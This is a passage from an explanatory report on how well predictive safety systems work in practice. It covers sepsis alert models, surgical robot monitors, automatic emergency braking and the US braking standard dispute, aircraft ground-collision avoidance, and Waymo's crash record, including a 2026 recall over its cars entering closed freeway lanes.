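The main evidence that TREWS saves lives comes from comparing patients by how quickly staff responded to alerts. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* gives the relative reduction as 18.2% and reports that antibiotics started 1.85 hours sooner.

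Nobody assigned patients to a fast or slow response at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose 1,000 patients have an obvious infection and a 12% risk of dying, and another 1,000 have several illnesses that make sepsis hard to recognise, with a 22% risk. Staff respond quickly to 80% of the obvious cases and 50% of the complicated ones. Suppose also that a fast response makes no difference to anyone's survival:

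| | Fast response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 800 | 200 |
| Complicated cases | 500 | 500 |
| Deaths | 96 + 110 = 206 | 24 + 110 = 134 |
| Mortality | 15.8% | 19.1% |

Because of confounding, mortality could be 3.3 percentage points lower with a fast response, as in the TREWS study, even if speed had no effect. Statisticians can adjust for differences that appear in the records, such as age and test results, but not for a nurse's impression that someone looks ill or for a ward being short of staff that night. The bias can also run the other way if staff respond faster to the sickest patients, making a fast response look useless or even harmful when it helps.

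A fairer test assigns alerts at random and compares everyone in each group, whether or not staff responded. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured patient outcomes or treatment. In one of these, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the control group. This is good evidence that alerts speed up treatment, but their effect on deaths is less certain.

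*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems, which makes a real benefit plausible. The figure covers sepsis alerts in general, so it doesn't show whether an alert has to be predictive to work.

### Alerts that staff ignore

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as alert fatigue, the "cry-wolf" effect described earlier. Clinicians using TREWS entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts, and for 73% within three hours.

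Multiplying each system's detection rate by its response rate gives a rough estimate of the share of sepsis cases in which staff respond to an alert. If staff respond equally often to true and false alerts, TREWS would lead to an evaluation within three hours in 0.82 × 0.73 = 60% of cases. With Epic's first version, staff would acknowledge any alert in 0.33 × 0.13 = 4% of cases, though this may be too low because some clinicians probably treat the patient without clicking on the alert. Still, the gap between the two systems is much wider than the difference in their detection rates.

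It is harder to establish why clinicians use one system and ignore the other. TREWS has fewer false alarms, and its developers worked closely with nurses and intensive-care doctors, but the hospitals and their support for staff also differed.

There is little direct evidence of how ignoring alerts affects patients, because studies of response time are confounded, as described above. Rellum and colleagues note that the blood pressure index generally reduced low blood pressure in trials as long as staff acted on enough of its alarms. Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision. If 24 of 25 alerts are false, a clinician who gave antibiotics every time would treat many people who didn't need them.

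### When treatment changes the label

A correct alert can look like a false alarm when treatment prevents the illness it predicted. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, and 40 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the cases. The records then show 20 cases of sepsis and 80 apparent false alarms, although 20 of those 80 patients would have developed sepsis without treatment.

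The error can then spread to the next version of the model. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will estimate a 20% risk for similar patients. With an alert threshold of 30%, it will no longer warn staff about them, so staff will stop treating them early and 40% will develop sepsis again.

The same problem affects studies of blood pressure. An anaesthetist who sees the pressure falling gives a drug, and the predicted low pressure does not occur. Rellum and colleagues had no record of when staff gave treatment, so they took sudden rises in pressure as signs of treatment and excluded the alerts that came before them. They acknowledge that any treatment they missed would have made the alerts look less accurate than they were.

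A sepsis alert can also make its own prediction appear correct. The usual research definition of sepsis requires a culture, antibiotics and signs of organ dysfunction. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics, a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason can then meet the definition. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. They found that sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the new model was introduced, and note that all four health systems had already used the old one. This makes a large new distortion unlikely, but doesn't rule out one that began with the old model. The definition also excludes patients with untreated sepsis, so missing them doesn't lower the model's measured accuracy.

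In TREWS, alerts can also affect the labels, because the system learns from clinicians' behaviour to improve its later predictions. If staff dismiss alerts because they are busy, the system could wrongly learn that those patients were never at risk.

Running a model silently, with its scores recorded but shown to nobody, avoids these effects as long as no other alert influences treatment. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both Epic models this way, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Withholding a random share of alerts would provide clean labels and remove the confounding in comparisons of outcomes, but some patients would go without a warning that might have helped them.

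### Surgical robots

In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments through a console, so the machine can record every movement in detail. Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, used such records to build one of the stronger monitors for this setting. It first identifies which step the surgeon is performing, then checks for errors typical of that step, because the same movement can be normal in one step and dangerous in another.

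For accidental or malicious system faults, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.88 and an average reaction window of 1.7 seconds. For operator errors, the score was 0.76 and the window only 0.057 seconds. No surgeon can respond to a warning in that time, so preventing those errors would require either an earlier warning or a robot that stops automatically.

Yasar and Alemzadeh tested the monitor on data from two surgical platforms, not on patients. An earlier study, *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019), tried a related approach in a laboratory with non-experts performing a single task, the removal of damaged tissue. It lists the steps needed before surgeons could use such a monitor in an operating theatre, including tests with a range of operators in realistic conditions and a safe way to alert the surgical team. An alarm that startles a surgeon during a cut could injure the patient.

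## Transport evidence: automatic braking and lane keeping

Automatic emergency braking warns the driver first, then applies the brakes itself if the driver doesn't, so unlike a hospital alert, it doesn't depend on someone responding. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, it can also add force when the driver brakes too gently. Almost all new cars in the US now have some version of it, so police records can show whether it prevents crashes on real roads.

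### Time to collision, warning and braking

The system tracks the vehicle ahead with sensors such as cameras and radar, as Claims Journal's *US to Require New Cars to Have Emergency Braking Systems by 2029* (2024) describes. In its simplest form, it makes the forecast introduced earlier:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

Suppose a car at 90 km/h (25 m/s) comes up behind a lorry travelling at 36 km/h (10 m/s), and the gap is 60 metres. The closing speed is 15 m/s, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. To avoid hitting the lorry, the car has to slow by 15 m/s. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by 15² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 19 metres as it slows, so it has to start braking by the time the gap is 19 metres, when the time to collision is about 1.25 seconds. A driver who takes a second to respond needs a warning at 2.25 seconds or earlier. A simple system could do nothing at 4 seconds, warn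 the driver at 2.5 and brake at 1.3.

The last safe moment to brake depends on speed. In general, it comes at a time to collision of

closing speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If the closing speed doubles to 30 m/s, the system has to start braking when the time to collision is 2.5 seconds instead of 1.25. A limit on time to collision is the same as a minimum gap that grows with the closing speed, so it is a borderline case between reactive and predictive monitors.

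Time to collision ignores braking. If two cars are driving 12 metres apart at 80 km/h, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. If the front car then brakes at 4.9 m/s², half the acceleration of gravity, the gap after one second is 9.6 metres and the closing speed is 4.9 m/s. The formula gives 1.9 seconds to collision, but the cars would collide in 1.2 seconds because the front car is still slowing down. The second-degree forecast described earlier would allow for this. Even if the second car can brake at 9 m/s², it has to start braking within about 1.5 seconds of the first to avoid a collision.

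### Why a crossing pedestrian is harder to forecast

Misjudging the speed of a vehicle in the same lane usually makes the system wrong about when a collision will happen, but misjudging a pedestrian can make it wrong about whether one will happen at all. In the 1.25 seconds of the lorry example, someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.75 metres, almost the width of a car. They could walk into the car's path, or stop after one step and stay out of it.

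Volkswagen made a similar point when it objected to the US braking standard. According to NHTSA (2024), Volkswagen argued that pedestrians may change direction to avoid a collision, so a car that brakes early may stop unnecessarily and get hit from behind.

An automatic braking system can't always wait for better evidence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, simulated one of the standard's tests, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, and found that the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid contact. A better model of pedestrian behaviour would help little here, because the car can't detect the pedestrian until it is almost too late.

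### Measuring the effect from crash records

The most detailed evidence on injuries comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between NHTSA and carmakers. Nine carmakers listed the safety systems on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, matched these vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million of them in crashes between 2016 and 2023, including 2.1 million in the types of crash the study needed. The government pays for the partnership, but the carmakers help choose and direct its research.

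Simply counting crashes would be misleading, because cars with automatic braking tend to be newer and have had less time on the road. The study instead used quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much each group of cars is on the road from crashes that the system shouldn't affect. For automatic braking, the relevant crashes are those in which the car hits the vehicle in front. The control crashes are those in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. The estimated reduction is

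1 − (relevant ÷ control, with the system) / (relevant ÷ control, without it)

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Car hits the vehicle in front | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |
|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 300 | 600 |
| Without automatic braking | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The control crashes suggest that the cars with automatic braking were on the road only 60% as much as the cars without it. Dividing each group's relevant crashes by its control crashes gives 300 ÷ 600 = 0.5 with automatic braking and 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 without it, so the estimated reduction is 50%. Comparing 300 crashes directly with 1,000 would give 70%, because it ignores the difference in time on the road. The real analysis also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

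The method fails if automatic braking affects the number of control crashes. A car that brakes suddenly might be more likely to get hit from behind, which would add control crashes and make the system look more effective than it is. If the number of control crashes rose by 5%, a true reduction of 46.6% would appear as 49.1%.

Some evidence suggests that this bias is small. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that a separate PARTS study used the mileage of individual vehicles and estimated a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from crash-based methods. If automatic braking had caused many more control crashes, the crash-based estimate should have been higher than the mileage-based one.

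So few cars from 2020 onwards lack automatic braking that there is almost nothing to compare equipped cars with. PARTS assumed that the gradual improvement among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019 would have continued at the same rate. If other features of newer cars improved faster than that, the study's estimate for automatic braking includes some of the effect of those features.

### What the study found

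The table shows the estimated reduction in each type of crash, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Lane keeping steers the car back when it drifts out of its lane, and lane centring steers continuously to keep it in the middle.

| System and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking: hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
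| Pedestrian braking: hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane-departure warning alone: leaving the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping: leaving the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring: leaving the road | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

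The "all crashes" category for pedestrian braking counts only crashes with at least a possible injury, because many collisions that leave a pedestrian unhurt are never reported to the police.

Automatic braking reduced crashes with the vehicle in front by 45.5% for cars from 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% for cars from 2021 to 2023, so newer versions seem to work better. Fatal and serious crashes fell by less, perhaps because they often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems aren't designed to handle.

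Every car with automatic braking in the study also had a forward collision warning, so the 49.1% includes crashes that drivers avoided by responding to the warning. The study doesn't separate the effects of the warning and the braking, or compare either with a simple reactive system. It is strong evidence that the combination works, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the forecast.

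### What limits the benefit

Automatic braking prevented a much smaller share of crashes with pedestrians than with other vehicles, even though it uses the same brakes for both. Part of the difference may come from how the study counts success. If the system slows a car without stopping it, a collision with another vehicle may be so gentle that nobody is hurt. But NHTSA estimates that a pedestrian hit at under 5 mph (8 km/h) has a 75% chance of a minor injury, so the crash would still count.

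That can't explain the whole gap. If pedestrian braking regularly slowed cars before impact, it should have turned many serious injuries into minor ones and greatly reduced fatal and serious crashes. The estimated reduction is 10%, and even the top of the confidence interval is under 18%. In most of these crashes, the system probably braked too late to make much difference or didn't brake at all. Crash records can't show whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them but made the wrong forecast.

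Lane keeping shows that an easier forecast doesn't guarantee a large benefit. A system can predict that a car will leave its lane from the car's own motion and the position of the lane markings, without predicting what another person will do. But lane keeping with a warning reduced road-departure crashes by only 5.3%.

One possible reason is that drivers switch lane keeping off. The carmakers' data show which systems the factory fitted, not whether they were on at the time of the crash, and PARTS cites earlier research which found that drivers use lane-keeping systems less than other safety features. If half the drivers had switched lane keeping off, but were otherwise similar to those who left it on, an average reduction of 5.3% would mean a reduction of 10.6% when the system was on. Over-reliance on the system, discussed earlier, could also reduce its benefit.

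Control crashes also measure exposure less well for lane keeping, because cars run off the road more often on fast rural roads, while rear-end collisions are more common elsewhere. The method could overstate the benefit of lane keeping if people who buy it drive less on rural roads than other drivers, or understate the benefit if they drive there more.

The results for lane systems suggest that systems that intervene work better than those that only warn the driver. A warning alone had no significant effect, whereas a warning with lane keeping did. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence is not conclusive and the real difference could be small. Adding lane centring made no clear difference to the total number of crashes.

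### Driver age, road and weather

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) uses the same data to look for conditions in which the systems might work less well. It compares the share of cars that have a system across different kinds of crash. Suppose 20% of all cars that hit the vehicle in front have automatic braking, but 25% of those that do so on ice have it. That share is a quarter higher on ice, which could mean that the system works less well there. It could also mean that automatic braking is more common in icy states, so the researchers checked whether the same pattern appeared among cars hit from behind.

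By this measure, cars with automatic braking were over-represented in crashes on ice, snow and loose surfaces, on curves, and among older drivers. The finding for ice is physically plausible. If the tyres allow only 2 m/s² of deceleration, the car in the lorry example has to start braking at a time to collision of 3.75 seconds instead of 1.25. A system that assumed a dry road would brake far too late, even with a perfect prediction of the lorry's movement. But about 98% of the crashes happened on dry or wet roads, and only 83 on mud, dirt, sand or gravel, so the estimates for unusual surfaces are less certain.

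The report doesn't measure effectiveness directly, but it cites an earlier PARTS study that did. In that study, automatic braking reduced crashes by 52.3% for drivers under 25, 49.7% for those aged 25 to 64, 42.4% for those aged 65 to 74, and 35.3% for those aged 75 and over. The braking itself doesn't depend on the driver's age, so the difference may arise because older drivers respond differently to the warning or have types of crash that the system is less able to prevent.

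Among people hit by cars with pedestrian braking, those aged 15 to 19 and those over 65 were over-represented. Control crashes couldn't be used to check this, because they don't involve a pedestrian. Teenagers may be over-represented because they walk and cycle where more cars have the system. Lighting made no significant difference to the pedestrian results, but with only 7,447 crashes in the analysis, the study could easily have missed an effect.

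For the full set of lane systems, drivers aged 65 and over were over-represented in crashes, as were roads with three lanes or with five or more. Complicated lane layouts may cause the systems to make errors, but the data don't show what happened in individual crashes.

### Braking for no reason

Automatic braking sometimes stops a car when there is nothing to hit. NHTSA reported in a 2024 document that these false activations occur in current cars and that manufacturers have issued recalls because a driver behind may not be able to stop in time. NHTSA has also opened several defect investigations into false braking and received requests from the public to investigate it.

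Nobody has published a reliable rate of false braking for the whole fleet. NHTSA says there isn't enough data to estimate one, and recalls and investigations can't provide it because they don't count every needless stop or the distance driven. The mileage study found no sign that automatic braking causes a large increase in cars being hit from behind, which is some indirect reassurance. But most false braking probably doesn't cause a crash, so it wouldn't appear in police records. It could still do harm if it led drivers to distrust the system or switch it off.

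The missing rate of false braking matters for regulation. When NHTSA calculated the costs and benefits of requiring better braking systems, it assumed that false braking would stay as common as it is now. It acknowledged that the estimated benefits would be lower without this assumption. But the estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, so false braking would have to become much worse to outweigh them.

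### The US standard and the dispute over test speeds

In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic braking to at least 95% of their US vehicles. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, reports that all of them have now met this goal. But the promise set a low standard. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

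Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires much more. It applies to passenger vehicles, trucks and buses of up to about 4.5 tonnes. Their automatic braking systems must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians, in daylight and in the dark. On a test track, vehicles must avoid all contact at up to 100 km/h. They must also pass two tests for false braking, warn the driver if the system malfunctions, and have no control whose only purpose is to switch the system off. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

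Carmakers object mainly to combining high test speeds with a ban on any contact. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² must start braking 0.6 seconds before the projected collision at 40 km/h, but 1.5 seconds before it at 100 km/h. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that having to predict collisions earlier will cause more false braking. Toyota adds that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do.

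NHTSA replied that these concerns were speculative, because the carmakers had no data showing that the standard would make false braking more common. An increase is still plausible, because doubling the horizon in the racing-car simulations described earlier sharply increased the share of warnings that were false. Those simulations used a different system and no real traffic, so they can't show how large the increase would be on the road.

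The two sides also disagree about whether cars can pass the tests. In NHTSA's 2023 research, the best all-round car avoided contact in every test except the one in which the vehicle ahead brakes from 80 km/h. In three of five runs of that test, it hit the vehicle at about 5 km/h or less. Another car passed all its runs of that test with a 12-metre gap. The Alliance argues that one car passing some of the time doesn't show that the whole fleet can comply, particularly as the standard doesn't allow repeat attempts. NHTSA points out that the best car cost less than the average new car and its makers hadn't designed it to meet the standard. The agency also says it can legally set requirements that force carmakers to improve their technology.

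Progress between model years supports NHTSA's case. The agency cites IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024, but the tests didn't cover the highest speeds in the standard.

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. This would make little difference to the forecast. At a deceleration of 9 m/s², a car needs only 0.43 metres to stop from 10 km/h, so a car travelling at 40 km/h could start braking just 0.04 seconds later if such contact were allowed. The Alliance reports that the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds in NHTSA's tests at 16 to 40 km/h. A car that brakes 0.15 seconds too late from 40 km/h hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h, so it would fail even with the 10 km/h allowance.

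NHTSA estimates that allowing contact would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, 3 more serious injuries and 1 more death among pedestrians each year. This would reduce the benefits of the pedestrian requirements by 4.9%.

NHTSA rejected most of the carmakers' requests in November 2024. The Alliance's president called the decision disastrous, and in January 2025 the group asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule. In April 2026, the deadline was still September 2029, but the government had told the court that it was preparing to propose a two-year extension.

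On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives the proposed deadlines as September 2031 for major carmakers and September 2032 for small ones. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA makes the change final, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. NHTSA's administrator said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Preliminary tests found that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking, which it lacked in 2024.

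Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, calls the delay to the automatic braking rule unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It argues that carmakers already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. It also finds it hard to understand why the government would delay the rule while speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking too.

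The 90% figure doesn't show that carmakers could meet the 2029 deadline, because it includes systems that would fail the new tests. The preliminary results for 2025 models are more relevant, but NHTSA didn't report in its announcement how many cars failed, at what speeds or by how much. Those details would show whether carmakers need two more years for the whole standard or only for its hardest tests.

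## Transport evidence: aircraft ground-collision avoidance and driverless cars

Police records show that automatic braking prevents crashes across a fleet, but they don't identify the drivers it saved. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulled the unconscious student pilot out of a dive over Arizona, takes control only at the last moment, so the Air Force can examine each rescue separately. By contrast, a driverless car's forecasts affect almost everything it does, so nobody can list the crashes they prevented.

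### How Auto GCAS decides when to pull up

Auto GCAS is a last-resort filter with one known fallback, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g (five times the force of gravity). It keeps calculating the path the aircraft would take if the system began this manoeuvre now, rather than forecasting what the pilot will do. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. The pilot flies as normal until the path no longer clears the ground, and then the system carries out the manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it returns control as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the terrain.

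Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s, and takes one second to roll its wings level. It loses 125 metres of height in that second. Gravity then cancels about 1g of its 5g pull-up, which leaves 4g, or 39 m/s², to bend the path upwards. The aircraft follows a circle with a radius of 250² ÷ 39 ≈ 1,600 metres, and loses another 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 215 metres before it is flying level. The whole recovery needs about 340 metres of height, or about 1,000 from a 60-degree dive at the same speed.

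A reactive monitor that took over at a fixed height would have to do so at 1,000 metres to cover the steeper dive, so it would interfere whenever a pilot deliberately flew lower. Forecasting avoids this problem, and is easier here than in most of the cases described so far because the system chooses the manoeuvre itself and the ground doesn't move.

### Why pilots leave it switched on

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. A system that interfered too often could therefore save fewer people.

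The designers wanted to avoid nuisance recoveries, which they defined as automatic recoveries that come before an alert pilot would have acted. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. For each recovery, the researchers measured the "time available", which is how much longer the pilot could have waited before the recovery would scrape the ground. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available.

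In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 190 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, so the system should take over between 530 and 340 metres above the terrain, ignoring the buffer. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the pilot's inaction is evidence that something is wrong. The system gets this evidence just by waiting, so it needs no model of human behaviour. A car's monitor can rarely wait this long before braking for a pedestrian.

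A recovery that starts late has to be forceful. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes a consensus that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive". Drivers in the racing simulator, however, felt more in control with a filter that intervened earlier and more gradually. Perhaps this is because the filter intervened so often, whereas a pilot might never experience a real recovery.

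Other design choices helped. The roll and pull-up match what pilots learn in training. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre or start it themselves. For low-level flying, they can also choose a setting with smaller buffers, which means fewer interruptions but less protection.

### Counting the rescues

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an earlier count. The page is undated, so the total may have risen since.

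These rescues are unusually good evidence because the system records data about every activation, and physics can be used to calculate how little time the pilot had left. Some doubt remains, since a conscious pilot with one second to spare might still have pulled up. There is much more doubt when a car brakes for a pedestrian who might have stopped anyway.

The tally is less useful for estimating how often the system works. AFRL says that controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Eleven rescues are too few to confirm the 98% figure. Even if the system had succeeded 11 times out of 11, its true success rate could be as low as 76% (the lower 95% confidence limit). Measuring the success rate would also require counting crashes of equipped aircraft, which a tally of rescues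 leaves out.

The system is designed not to activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, when its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or when equipment the system depends on has failed, so it can't prevent crashes in those conditions. Hobbs and colleagues explain the last condition with the example of a navigation fault that could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Avoiding collisions with other aircraft requires a separate system, which chooses between nine manoeuvres instead of using one.

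The record doesn't compare Auto GCAS with a warning alone. According to the 2025 design paper, ground-proximity warnings had already reduced accidents considerably, but they still depend on the pilot to respond. Auto GCAS therefore helps by acting automatically as well as by forecasting. The two effects are hard to separate, since pilots would probably not tolerate automatic control if inaccurate forecasts caused needless recoveries.

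### Forecasts inside a driverless car

A driverless car forecasts where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians may go over the next few seconds. Its planning software compares possible routes and speeds with those forecasts, then picks a route and speed that make progress without a likely collision. The forecasts therefore affect how the car drives in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies.

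Suppose a driverless car forecasts that a cyclist will swing out to pass a parked van, so it slows a little and leaves more room. If no crash follows, no record shows that the forecast prevented one. With Auto GCAS, investigators can compare the recovery with what the pilot was doing. The driverless car has no separate driver for such a comparison, and its software might have slowed down without the forecast because the road was narrow.

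### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the same distance. Crashes with a serious or fatal injury were 95% less frequent. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to test for an effect on deaths alone.

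The figures include every crash, whoever was at fault. The human rate comes from police reports, and Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because people never report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and the reduction would be 74%. The rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated was 82% lower than the human rate with no such adjustment, so under-reporting can't explain most of the difference.

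The percentage reduction depends heavily on the human drivers in each city. Waymo's rates were similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction was therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an outside analysis by IIHS of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but a higher rate in Austin. The two analyses cover different periods and types of crash, so the lower figure doesn't contradict Waymo's.

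The breakdown by type of crash gives some clues about where the benefit comes from:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end crashes fell the least and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo car, which a better forecast can't always prevent. Unnecessary braking could also contribute, but the table doesn't show which vehicle was in front.

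### Comparing the software with an attentive driver

The human drivers in Waymo's comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. For some tests of collision avoidance, Waymo instead uses a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). The model estimates when such a driver would respond and what they would do, so a simulation can put the modelled driver and the software in the same situation.

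Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. An attentive driver who takes one second to respond covers 14 metres before braking. Braking at 6 m/s², the car then hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. If software responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard, the car stops almost 5 metres short of the pedestrian. The software does better than the attentive driver without forecasting anything the pedestrian does, so even this stricter benchmark doesn't isolate the value of prediction. Isolating it would require a comparison with a version of the software that reacts just as quickly but doesn't forecast what other people will do.

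Waymo can't easily turn the model into a crash rate for real roads, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive. Waymo also reports that in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is better evidence of collision avoidance, because software that obeys the speed limit and isn't impaired by alcohol may not start many conflicts.

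### How much credit the forecast deserves

The 82% reduction on real roads reflects all the differences between a Waymo car and an average human-driven one. The software doesn't get tired, the sensors cover all directions, and a remote worker can help in unusual situations. Any of these could prevent crashes without better prediction.

The fall in single-vehicle crashes is the best evidence that features other than prediction matter a great deal. These crashes fell by 97%, slightly more than crashes with pedestrians, even though most single-vehicle crashes probably involve no other person whose movements the car has to predict. Sobriety, attention and a sensible speed could account for most of that reduction.

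Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the difference.

The pedestrian results suggest that it helps to control the car throughout the drive, not only in an emergency. Automatic pedestrian braking in ordinary cars reduced injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by 8.5%, while Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. The studies used different methods and places, so the figures can't be compared exactly. But an ordinary car's system usually acts in the last second or two, after a person has chosen the speed. A driverless car can slow down well before that, and may do so partly because of a forecast.

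Even a perfect experiment might not give a single figure for how much forecasting contributes to safety, because many crashes can be prevented in more than one way. Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes. Attention and careful speed would prevent 70 of them, forecasting alone would prevent 50, and all three together would prevent 82. Adding forecasting would then prevent 50 crashes if the car had neither of the other features, but only 12 more if it already had both.

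For a designer deciding whether to improve a driverless car's forecasts of other road users, the safety benefit of the forecasts alone is more useful to know than the benefit of the whole system. Measuring it would require driving the same car with and without the forecasts, which would be too dangerous on public roads. A company could do this in simulation, but the result would depend on how realistically the simulated people behaved. Waymo's crash data don't include such a comparison.

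### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a reliable comparison. In 2026, the cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, describes the earlier cases. Six times in April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under active construction. The filing attributes the defect to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give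 them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one.

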